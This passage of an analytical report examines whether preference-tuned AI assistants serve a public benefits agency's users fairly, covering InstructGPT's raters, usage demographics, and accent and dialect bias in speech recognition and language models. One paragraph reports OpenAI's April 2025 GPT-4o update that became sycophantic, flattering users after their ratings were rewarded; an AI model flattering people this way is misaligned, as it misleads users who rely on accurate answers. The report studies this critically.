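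The strongest reply in defense of preference data is that someone has to judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being clear or respectful, and that judgment looks much like a rating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this. They point out that InstructGPT's raters judged answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness rather than reporting their own wishes as users. Existing methods therefore already train models towards standards of a kind.

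The remaining disagreement is over what to ask people. When an agency asks which of two answers they prefer, they may choose the long one with headings. The agency could instead ask what they would do next and check their replies against the rules, which works even if their preferences are unstable. The argument for this approach is strong for questions about eligibility or deadlines. It is weaker for tone, because an agency can hardly judge whether an answer is respectful without asking the people who receive it.

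### Some people need a person

In the earlier example, 5 percent of a group could not use the assistant at all, so even perfect tuning would not help them. For the same reason, Ofgem expects energy suppliers to keep a telephone line for people who cannot use digital services.

Other people could use an assistant but will not. Research reviewed by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggests that people lose confidence in an automated system faster than in a person when both make the same mistake, and that they favor human involvement even without evidence that it improves the result. Men, younger people and the better educated tend to view AI more favorably, so refusal will probably be most common among older and less educated people, whom a developer's early feedback is also likely to miss.

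Some problems also need a person with the power to act. The family in Orlando whose baby depended on machines needed someone who could turn the electricity back on, and a clearer explanation of the company's payment policy would not have helped.

Critics can answer that staff are expensive, make mistakes of their own and keep people waiting, and that spending on them does not improve the assistant most people will use. The earlier figures support this. Of every 100 people in that group, 5 cannot use the assistant, about 14 get a wrong answer, and about 16 get a correct answer they do not understand. A telephone line for the 5 who cannot use the assistant would not help the other 30 people.

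Those 30 could call too, if the assistant offered to transfer them early. This would help the 16 who know they are confused more than the 14 who have a wrong answer and no reason to doubt it. Staffed channels are therefore necessary, but even an agency with an excellent telephone line still has to decide whether to use the commercial model as it comes, retrain it on the public's feedback, or hold it to a standard the agency sets.

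### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement depends on things researchers can measure, such as how much the raters and early users differ from the public, and in what respects. A difference in age or nationality matters only if it changes which answers people choose or can use.

Another open question is whether current models serve speakers of some dialects, or people who read with difficulty, worse than others. If they do not, the case for using commercially tuned behavior in a public service is largely made, however unrepresentative the raters were. Older results settle little, because a gap that researchers found in a 2022 model may have closed since or may have persisted despite later improvements.

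If there are gaps, preference training may have caused them by rewarding long answers in formal English. But a base model may also handle a dialect badly because its training documents contained little of it, and in that case new ratings from the public might change little. The best way to tell these causes apart is to compare the same model before and after preference training.

The last question is what closes a gap in how well an assistant serves different groups. If a well-written instruction and a good document search are enough, an agency has no reason to pay for re-tuning, which is further training to change a model's target behavior for a new population. If they raise the average but don't help the worst-served group, the case for re-tuning is much stronger, and the agency then has to choose between training on people's ratings and training on whether people understood the answers.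 What works will also affect how many staff the agency needs, although people who cannot use an assistant at all will need staff either way.

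## How early users and paid raters differ from the public

InstructGPT, one of the oldest assistants, is also the one with the best documentation of whose judgments shaped it. When OpenAI described it in 2022, the company disclosed where it found its raters, how it chose them, the age and education of many of them, and what its customers wanted the model to do.

### The customers and contractors behind InstructGPT

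Early adopters of OpenAI's API, the interface businesses and programmers use to build on its models, supplied most of the prompts, and their requests determined which tasks the model practiced. Paid contractors judged the answers.

The most common of those requests, at 45.6 percent of the prompts, was for new text, such as an advertisement or a short story. Another 12.4 percent were general questions, and 11.2 percent were requests for ideas. Only 2.6 percent were questions about a text supplied with the prompt, which is the task closest to answering a benefits claimant from an agency's own rules. About 96 percent of the prompts were in English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99 percent or more. The company took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organization, which kept a large customer from dominating the data but did not add prompts from people who were not customers.

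Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened candidates partly by how often the candidates agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize.

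Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17 percent, so the group differed from typical American technology enthusiasts. But they were young and well educated. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Nearly 90 percent had a university degree, and all had finished high school.

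The guide for the final evaluations told raters to favor clear writing, mark down long or rambling answers and, in borderline cases, choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater with a master's degree could follow that guide and still approve a sentence that the claimant in the earlier example would have to read three times.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers who instructed them. They called the raters "clearly not representative" of everyone the models affect, and explained that a small team working full time was easier to communicate with. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's customers were not representative of all users, and that a customer's interests can differ from those of the people using its product. For example,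 a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

### What the test with new raters could show

A model trained on the choices of only forty people might have learned their quirks. To check, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a second set of contractors who had produced none of the training data. These raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as the first set. The team also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for raters whose choices had been in the training data.

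This is good evidence that the reward model had learned something the contractors shared, but poor evidence about the public, because the new raters came from the same two vendors. Although they had skipped the screening test, they still worked online, in English, for companies that sell data to AI developers. A second sample from the same source can show how much the first sample's results depended on chance, but it can't reveal a bias that both samples share. If nobody in either group reads with difficulty, the two groups can agree perfectly about clarity and both be wrong about what a poor reader can follow.

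The main comparison was also an easy one, because GPT-3 had not been trained to answer requests. The original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. A person with little schooling would probably have made the same choice, but the comparison does not show which of two competent answers that person could use. Ouyang and colleagues called the test preliminary and said that broader groups of users needed study.

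### Who uses assistants now

Much less is public about the raters behind current models. Anthropic confirms that it still pays workers to compare answers, but the laboratories guard their preference data, so an agency choosing a model in 2026 generally cannot find out how many of the model's raters were over 65 or left school early. Researchers can give a model opinion surveys before and after tuning, but the results are only indirect evidence of who the raters were.

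Information about users is better and shows how far assistants have spread since their first years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports the share of U.S. adults in each age group who use ChatGPT.

| Age | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| All adults | 18% | 34% | 44% |

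In 2023, adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those 65 and over to have used ChatGPT. By 2026, they were about three times as likely to use it, but the gap had grown from 29 percentage points to 42. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, so the latest change in the series is less certain than the earlier ones.

Rogers classed the first 16 percent of people to adopt a technology as innovators and early adopters. ChatGPT use had passed 16 percent among all American adults by 2023, but among those 65 and over it did so only between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Most older Americans who use ChatGPT are therefore still early adopters for their age, and the 81 percent who don't use it may want different things from an assistant.

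The gap between men and women has closed faster. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a study by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, who analyzed 1.5 million conversations. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. The company concluded that its users had come to resemble the general adult population. That may be fair for gender but is wrong for age, because users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of the messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes the same research.

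Differences between countries are also shrinking. By May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Growth rates can overstate progress in countries that start with few users, since use grows fivefold when it goes from 1 percent of adults to 5 percent, yet 95 percent still do not use the product. Levels of use are more informative, and Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that these no longer differ much between Brazil and the United States.

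Education and income matter most for a benefits agency, and the evidence on them is the weakest. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks users down by age and type of first name, but not by schooling or income. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge messages that may be AI-written, collected data on both from 647 participants. More educated participants used chatbots slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.087, so education accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in use. Income had no significant effect. However, a sample can show little about people with very low literacy if few of them take part in written studies.

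The British communications regulator Ofcom found that 54 percent of adults use AI tools, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The Government Digital Service quoted those figures in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) when it launched GOV.UK Chat, which people can reach only through a smartphone app. Ofcom's finding that 6 percent of adults have no internet access at home, unchanged in a year, bears more directly on a duty to serve everyone. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have …* (2026) reports that 83 percent of those adults are 65 or over.

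As the users changed, so did their requests. OpenAI classifies about half of consumer messages as asking for information or advice and 40 percent as asking the model to produce something. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal matters made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as paid work. Pakistanis often translated between Urdu and English, while Indians and Brazilians asked about health. OpenAI's categories hide such local uses, because "practical guidance" covers both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

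This is much closer to what a public agency's users ask for than the advertisements and stories of 2022, and it strengthens the argument that commercially tuned behavior transfers. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found their participants through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and describe them all as digitally literate. Two thirds were men. Although the study was designed to look beyond rich countries, its participants resemble paid raters in an important way because they also earn money from small online jobs.

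### From the people who use an assistant to the people who rate it

In rich countries, mass adoption means that users are largely no longer a tiny, specialized group. Feedback has broadened less, because a company learns most from people who use its product often and take the time to rate it.

Use varied widely among the participants who donated their conversations. They averaged 162 conversations each, but the median was 60. The least active quarter had 15 or fewer each, which is at most about 2 percent of all the conversations. The most active quarter had at least 193 each, which is at least 30 percent. If everyone rated the same share of their conversations, the most active quarter would supply at least 13 times as many ratings as the least active quarter.

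Differences in willingness to rate can add to differences in who uses a product. Pew found that 61 percent of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over, so the younger group is about 3.2 times as likely to use it. If younger users were also twice as likely as older users to press a feedback button, a hypothetical ratio, young adults would be about 6.4 times as likely as older adults to give feedback.

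People who never use an assistant cannot give feedback on it, but a model can still affect them, as Ziems and colleagues point out. When a doctor uses a model to write up clinical notes, the notes affect the patient, who does not use the model. A claimant whose caseworker relies on an assistant is in the same position.

Users' ratings can noticeably change a model's behavior. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behavior called sycophancy. The company explained in May that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

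The tests before release had mostly looked good, including a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. User ratings could also mislead a public service, since a claimant who is not entitled to rent support may well give a thumbs-down to an answer that says so and a thumbs-up to one that offers false hope.

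OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the problem. The company also did not describe the users who gave the ratings, and a perfectly representative group might have rewarded flattery just as much. The episode is therefore strong evidence that live ratings matter, but it does little to show that the wrong people were giving them. It supports the view that preferences are a poor target more than it supports collecting them from a broader public.

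### When a different mix of raters reverses the result

A small example shows how an unrepresentative mix of raters combines with a difference in preferences. Suppose answer X is long and detailed, answer Y is short, and two groups differ in which they prefer.

| | Prefers X | Share of raters | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Group B | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The share of each population that prefers X is then:

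Raters: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Public: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into differences in reward. With the raters' choices, X scores higher than Y by log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. With the public's choices, the difference is log(0.46/0.54) = −0.16. Training on the raters' choices therefore pushes the assistant towards X, while training on the public's would push it towards Y.

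Optimization can make this much worse. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the penalty on drift, β, is 0.1, a model trained optimally on the raters' choices would give X (0.62/0.38)^10, or about 134, times as often as Y. It would almost never give Y, even though most of the public prefers Y.

The raters' figure exceeds the public's by 16 percentage points, which is exactly the product of two gaps. Group A's share of the raters is 40 points higher than its share of the public, and its preference for X is 40 points stronger than group B's:

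0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

If either gap is zero, the error is zero. Suppose that 60 percent of group B had preferred X instead of 30 percent. Then 68 percent of the raters and 64 percent of the public would prefer X, and data from either would train the model in the same direction, even though group B is still badly underrepresented. A small error can reverse the result only when the public is almost evenly divided.

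The developer could correct the mix by giving group B's judgments more weight, if it knows who belongs to the group and has enough of their judgments. But a correct average would still not serve everyone, since 46 percent of the public in this example prefers the losing answer.

### Whether background changes judgments

The figures on users and raters leave little doubt that the first gap, in who takes part, can be large. Measuring the second gap, in what people prefer, requires studies that record both people's judgments and their backgrounds. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens built one of the larger datasets of this kind, POPQUORN, which contains 45,000 responses from 1,484 people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants for research. The sample matched the U.S. population in sex, age and race, but not in education or income.

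Participants did one of four tasks. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were from 1 to 5, and others rated the politeness of work emails on the same scale. A third group rewrote emails to make them more polite. A fourth group read short passages and highlighted the answer to a question about each, or had to recognize that the passage didn't answer it.

Ratings varied with participants' backgrounds, usually by less than a point. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White participants did. People aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.49 points more offensive than people aged 25 to 29. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender or education.

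Education did matter for politeness ratings. People with a college degree rated the same emails 0.145 points less polite than people who had only finished high school, and those with a graduate degree rated them 0.135 points less polite. Both differences are less than a fifth of the average 0.8-point increase when participants rewrote the emails to be more polite.

Some of these differences are less certain than they look. Pei and Jurgens's model accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for the habits of individual raters. Each person rated 50 items, and someone who is strict about the first will probably be strict about the rest, so 50 ratings from one person carry less information than 50 ratings from different people. If such habits account for a tenth of the remaining variation, the margins of error should be about 2.4 times as wide. The difference between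 Black and Asian participants' offensiveness ratings would then no longer be statistically significant, but the effect of education on politeness ratings still would be.

A more basic limitation is that a strict rater and a lenient one can have identical preferences. If graduates score every email 0.14 points lower than other people do, both groups will still choose the same email from any pair. An equal shift in both scores cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The shift matters when a developer uses absolute judgments, such as filtering out every comment that scores above 3 for offensiveness or counting thumbs-up ratings.

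One of the paper's results bears on how groups order the same comments. Pei and Jurgens compared each group's average ratings with offensiveness scores the comments had received in an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens concluded that the earlier scores probably reflected the views of White raters.

Sample size could explain much of that difference. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the U.S. population, perhaps six of the nine would come from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so it will correlate more strongly with any other set of scores. Given the low agreement Pei and Jurgens measured among their raters, averaging six ratings would by itself raise a correlation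 from 0.42 to 0.66. The groups may still rank the comments differently, but this comparison cannot show that they do.

Other research suggests that demographic categories predict an individual's judgments poorly. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding raters' demographic details to models of how each person labels toxic comments did not significantly improve the predictions. Two people of the same age, sex and education often disagree, so filling quotas for age and race will not reliably capture the range of opinion in a population, even if groups differ on average.

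The reading task may matter more for a public service than the ratings do, because its questions had right answers. Pei and Jurgens scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the official answer. Participants with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. The scores are only a rough measure of comprehension, because participants often lost marks for highlighting too many words, and in 8 of the 50 cases the researchers inspected, the participants were right and the official answer was wrong.

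Even so, reading performance differed among people who had all chosen to do written tasks for money. The lowest level of education in the analysis was a high school diploma. A benefits agency also serves people who left school without one, and neither POPQUORN nor the survey of InstructGPT's raters indicates which answers those people would choose or could follow.

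## How well assistants serve speakers of other dialects and languages

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. In African American English, which more than 30 million people speak, "he be staying with me" means that he stays regularly. If a benefits claimant writes this about her brother and a model interprets it as a clumsy way of saying that he is there this week, the model could give her the wrong answer about her rent.

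Speakers of other dialects and languages can get worse service in three ways. Speech recognition may get their words wrong when they call, the model may misunderstand a question it received correctly, or it may understand them but answer in a condescending tone or judge them less favorably. Speech recognition still performs badly on some accents. The gap in comprehension had become small in the best language model that researchers tested in late 2024. Models tested in 2026 still showed small biases in judgment. None of these studies covers the leading commercial language models of late 2026.

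### Mishearing callers

Public bodies and utilities depend on the telephone, and many now want software to answer their calls. The usual measure of a speech recognizer's mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number in a careful human transcript.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. A transcript with an error rate above 50 percent is close to useless, and this happened with 23 percent of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6 percent of the clips of white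 speakers.

The gap in error rates came mainly from pronunciation rather than grammar, since it was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few features of African American English, had error rates close to those of white Californians. Raters' preferences cannot explain this kind of failure, because it happens before the assistant receives the question.

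Those recognizers are long out of date. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the problem had faded as systems grew, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those, the Irish comparison, it widened again with the last few releases.

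Metzger and colleagues picked the worst-served accent in each set, so their figures overstate the gap for most speakers, although speakers of those accents are the ones a duty to serve everyone has to protect. Ordering the systems by release date also mixes products with different aims. The largest setback, 65 points, came with MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages and which no agency has to buy. With only 16 systems, a test of statistical significance could also miss a moderate improvement. The study is good evidence that a new recognizer may be worse for some accents than the one it replaces, but weaker evidence that the best available recognizer has not improved.

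Developers could easily miss such a setback. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems covered accent diversity at all.

A ten-point gap in accuracy matters more than it seems to because errors compound. If a speech recognizer transcribes each character of an eight-character account number correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole number right 66 percent of the time. At 85 percent per character, that falls to 27 percent.

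Newer voice agents process speech without transcribing it first. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on simulated customer-service calls. With clear American voices, the agents completed between 31 and 51 percent of the tasks, whereas GPT-5 completed 85 percent in text. Accents reduced performance more than noise or interruptions did, but the effect varied by product. xAI's agent lost 38 percent of its capability, while Google's lost almost none. Yet xAI's agent completed slightly more tasks overall than its rivals, so an agency that went by the average would have chosen a product that handles accents badly.

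The callers in that test were synthetic voices, and Sierra, which did most of the work, sells customer-service agents. An agency would need to repeat the comparison with real callers. Still, the result for Google's agent suggests that agents don't have to perform much worse for callers with accents.

Regional American accents may now be a smaller problem than accents that reflect another language. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that, in models that transcribe individual speech sounds, most regional groups in the United States had error rates near or slightly below the average, while speakers labeled "Latino" and "Asian" in the data had the highest. A recognizer may even fail to identify a caller's language as English. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), OpenAI's Whisper detected the language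 with 100 percent accuracy for Midwestern English and 61.4 percent for Malaysian-accented English.

Speech recognition works much worse for Jamaican Patois, which many linguists consider a language of its own. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites research by Madden and colleagues in which the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89 percent on Patois. After further training on Patois recordings, a smaller version reached 30 percent. That is still a poor rate for an emergency line, but the researchers had collected only about 43 hours of speech. According to the formula they fitted, doubling the recordings cuts the error rate by about 17 percent, and doubling the size of the model cuts it by about 16. A public body can collect more recordings much more easily than it can build a larger model.

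Error rates do not measure the work that users do to make themselves understood. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of minority American dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most felt that voice technology did not account for their cultural background and that they had to keep adjusting to it, by switching to a more standard dialect or overpronouncing words. Participants often blamed themselves when the system failed, even though they knew it was not designed for people like them. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

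Many of these conversations would appear as successes in a company's call records. The survey probably understates the problem too, because it included only regular users of voice technology, which excluded people who had given up on it or never tried it. The participants were also young, with an average age between 23 and 34 in each of the four places.

### Misreading written questions

Typed questions avoid speech recognition but can still contain dialect. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a test called ReDial by hiring 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers checked one another's wording for naturalness, and other people checked that no information was lost. Each question kept its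 original correct answer, so a lower score on the rewritten version reflects the wording.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |

Most of GPT-4o's drop comes from 240 questions about how long a set of steps would take when some of them could happen at the same time. Its score on these fell from 78.3 percent to 31.2 percent in the dialect version, which accounts for about 113 of the roughly 141 correct answers it lost overall. When Lin and colleagues told it to reason step by step, its score on the dialect version rose to 66.2 percent.

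The o1 model, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, was more accurate on the dialect questions than GPT-4o was on the standard English ones. But it still made about a quarter more errors in dialect than in standard English (13.4 percent against 10.8), a statistically significant difference.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread and that neither larger models nor more elaborate reasoning will easily solve it. They also told models to restate each question in standard English before answering. This generally helped, but it made the answers longer and more expensive, and the models still scored lower on the dialect questions than they had on the standard English ones without this step. Their table supports a more hopeful view of models that reason, although it includes only one.

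More recent evidence supports this. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews and asked models to find five grammatical features of the dialect, including the habitual "be". They scored the models on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a feature or reports one that is not there. Using a prompt it had written itself, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 with reasoning on and 0.69 with it off. An agency that disables reasoning to save money or time may therefore lose much of the improvement for dialect speakers.

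Identifying a dialect feature when asked is easier than accounting for it unprompted while working out what someone is entitled to. ReDial comes closer to testing the harder task, but its programming problems have little to do with public services. An agency could use the same method by paying local people to rewrite, in their own dialect, a few hundred of its past questions whose correct answers it already knows.

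The evidence on other varieties of English is thinner. Multi-VALUE, a test that Caleb Ziems and colleagues released in 2023, covers several of them by applying grammatical rules to standard English, and the models of the time did worse on the altered text. Michael Ryan and colleagues found in 2024 that models were less accurate at identifying what speakers of Indian and Nigerian English wanted from a conversation, and an agency's assistant has to identify this before it can do anything else. These results don't show how a model handles a minority language, because a reader of standard English can usually understand African American English with some effort, while an assistant for an agency in Wales needs to have learned Welsh.

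### Judging the speaker

A model that interprets a message correctly may still associate its writer with negative traits. Sociolinguists have long studied this bias in people by playing them recordings that differ only in language or dialect and asking what the speaker is like. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, and a second set of unpaired tweets. They put each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

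All 12 model versions the researchers tested, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with more negative traits than Americans had associated with African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When sentencing defendants for murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of dialect speakers and 22.8 percent of standard English speakers.

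These averages include small, old models that no agency would use, and no court would decide a case on a tweet. But larger models showed more of the hidden prejudice than smaller ones, so the models' age is little reason to discount the results. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and found that training on human feedback improved the model's associations with African Americans when the group was named, but did not significantly change its associations with the dialect.

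An assistant that only explains the rules rarely has to judge anyone's character. The risk is greater when an agency uses the same model to summarize a claim for a caseworker or to pick out claims that look suspicious.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the experiment on ten openly downloadable models, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English. They asked how each model would describe the speaker as a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate. On average across the three roles, negative words were about 17 percent more likely after African American English than after standard American English, and about 13 percent more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. Standard Nigerian English made negative words less likely, so bias against Nigerians does not by itself explain the result for Pidgin.

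These effects are statistically small. The researchers also ran a control with sentences expressing trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger than the differences these produced. For Nigerian Pidgin, some of the shift does not look like prejudice. Both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely as descriptions of a roommate, which suggests that unfamiliar text made the models' predictions less orderly. The evidence of a coherent bias is stronger for African American English, because positive words became less likely and negative words more likely. In the tenant setting, the closest to a decision about rent support, the likelihood of negative words barely changed, but positive words were about 20 percent less likely.

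*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how OpenAI's models reply to everyday messages in ten varieties of English. Native speakers of each variety rated 879 examples on five-point scales. When GPT-3.5 replied without special instructions, raters found its replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, which included Irish, Indian and Jamaican English, on average 25 percent more demeaning, 19 percent more stereotyping and 15 percent more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. They also rated these replies 9 percent worse at understanding the message but about 10 percent more respectful, perhaps because formal English sounds polite.

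African American English was an exception on stereotyping, where its speakers reported no worse treatment. That result is in tension with the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, although this study measures the replies users see, while theirs measures associations that may never appear in a reply.

Some of the difference in ratings may have nothing to do with the model. Speakers of each variety rated only replies to their own, so a group that rates more harshly would make the replies to its variety look worse. The messages also came from different sources, such as Reddit posts for standard English and personal letters for Indian and Kenyan English. Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with an instruction to imitate the writer's style, so they did not measure how it replied by default. Both models are now several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to how native speakers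 would rate a current model, though it gives good reason to have them do so.

### Whether the tests use real dialect

Many of these comparisons use sentences that no speaker of the dialect wrote. Human translation is slow, so researchers often apply grammatical rules to standard English or ask a language model to rewrite it. Abdullah and Orji used a model to write the sentences in both of their Nigerian varieties, although two native speakers then checked them. A test written by a model partly measures how that model renders the dialect, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the three models it examined do not use the dialect's grammar as native speakers do.

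Tests that use artificial dialect can understate the gap in how well assistants serve dialect speakers. Lin and colleagues used rules to add features of African American English to their standard questions, but even when they added the most features, scores fell noticeably less than with versions written by people. The rules changed grammar but did not reproduce phrases such as "wrap it up" for encoding an answer. GPT-4o also treated "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, as a general remark rather than an instruction to use that name.

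A test that rewrites every line with several dialect features at once can also make a gap look too large, because most people don't talk that way. Hofmann and colleagues found that a greater density of features produced stronger stereotypes. The interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used give some idea of ordinary speech, since they chose only conversations between African Americans who knew each other well. They checked 500 turns for five features and found 106 instances, so at most about a fifth of the turns contained any of the five, though speakers also mark the dialect in other ways.

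Many speakers will switch to standard English when they write to an agency, as Liang and Wassink's participants did with machines, and the written tests may overstate the risk for them. The risk is greatest for people who cannot easily switch, or who are too upset or hurried to try. Hofmann and colleagues, like Abdullah and Orji, took their dialect text from tweets, which are a poor model of what either group would write to an agency.

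*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes one partial remedy, keeping only examples that human annotators find natural and on which the model's predictions are stable. After this filtering, six downloadable models still favored standard English continuations of African American English. The bias is therefore probably not just a product of bad translation, but its size in real use remains uncertain. Anonymized messages from actual users, shared with their consent, would measure it better than another translated test.

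### What speakers want in a reply

Whether a reply in standard English counts as a failure depends on what the person wanted. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* treats it as a bias and offers a way to remove it by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. De Timmerman and colleagues also measured how far models adapt by asking them to supply the next turn in a recorded conversation. At least one of the five features appeared in 5 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns, compared with 14 percent of the turns people had spoken. The researchers would like models to adapt to a speaker without being asked.

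The speakers researchers have consulted are much less keen on chatbots using their dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favorably the more of the dialect the chatbots used. They also cite a study from the same year by Basoah and colleagues, which found that African American users felt alienated when AI writing tools failed to recognize their dialect and also when the tools tried to imitate it.

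Fleisig and colleagues found much the same across all ten varieties. When GPT-3.5 was told to match the writer's style, its replies showed 9 percent more stereotyping and 6 percent less comprehension of the message. GPT-4's imitations showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 18 percent more stereotyping. One speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect, and a Singaporean found an exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy". But a Nigerian participant was glad that ChatGPT seemed to respond like people from home, and a Jamaican was impressed by how much Patois it understood.

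These are small groups of research volunteers, and their reactions to clumsy imitation by older models may not carry over to a model that imitates dialect well. Still, the safer default for a public agency is an assistant that understands dialect without remarking on it or correcting it, and answers in plain standard English. Training a model to produce more dialect would raise its score on some of the tests above but make the service worse for many of the people the training was meant to help.

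A person who speaks little English is in a different position, because they may not understand an answer in English. The assistant should reply in the person's own language if it is competent in it. Patois and Nigerian Pidgin fall between the two cases, and an agency with many such users would do best to offer a choice. The agency should not have much trouble finding people to ask, since Liang and Wassink found that most of their participants were willing to help improve the systems despite years of being misheard.

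## How well assistants serve people with low literacy or little schooling

Someone who speaks standard English at home may still be unable to follow an assistant's written answer, because reading is a separate skill. A model might give people who read poorly worse answers than others get, or it might give everyone the same correct answer in a form they cannot use. Some models released in 2024 answered less accurately when told that a user had little education, but studies of other models show no consistent pattern. Answers that are too hard to use are probably the bigger problem, though researchers have rarely studied this with people who read poorly.

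### How many adults read poorly

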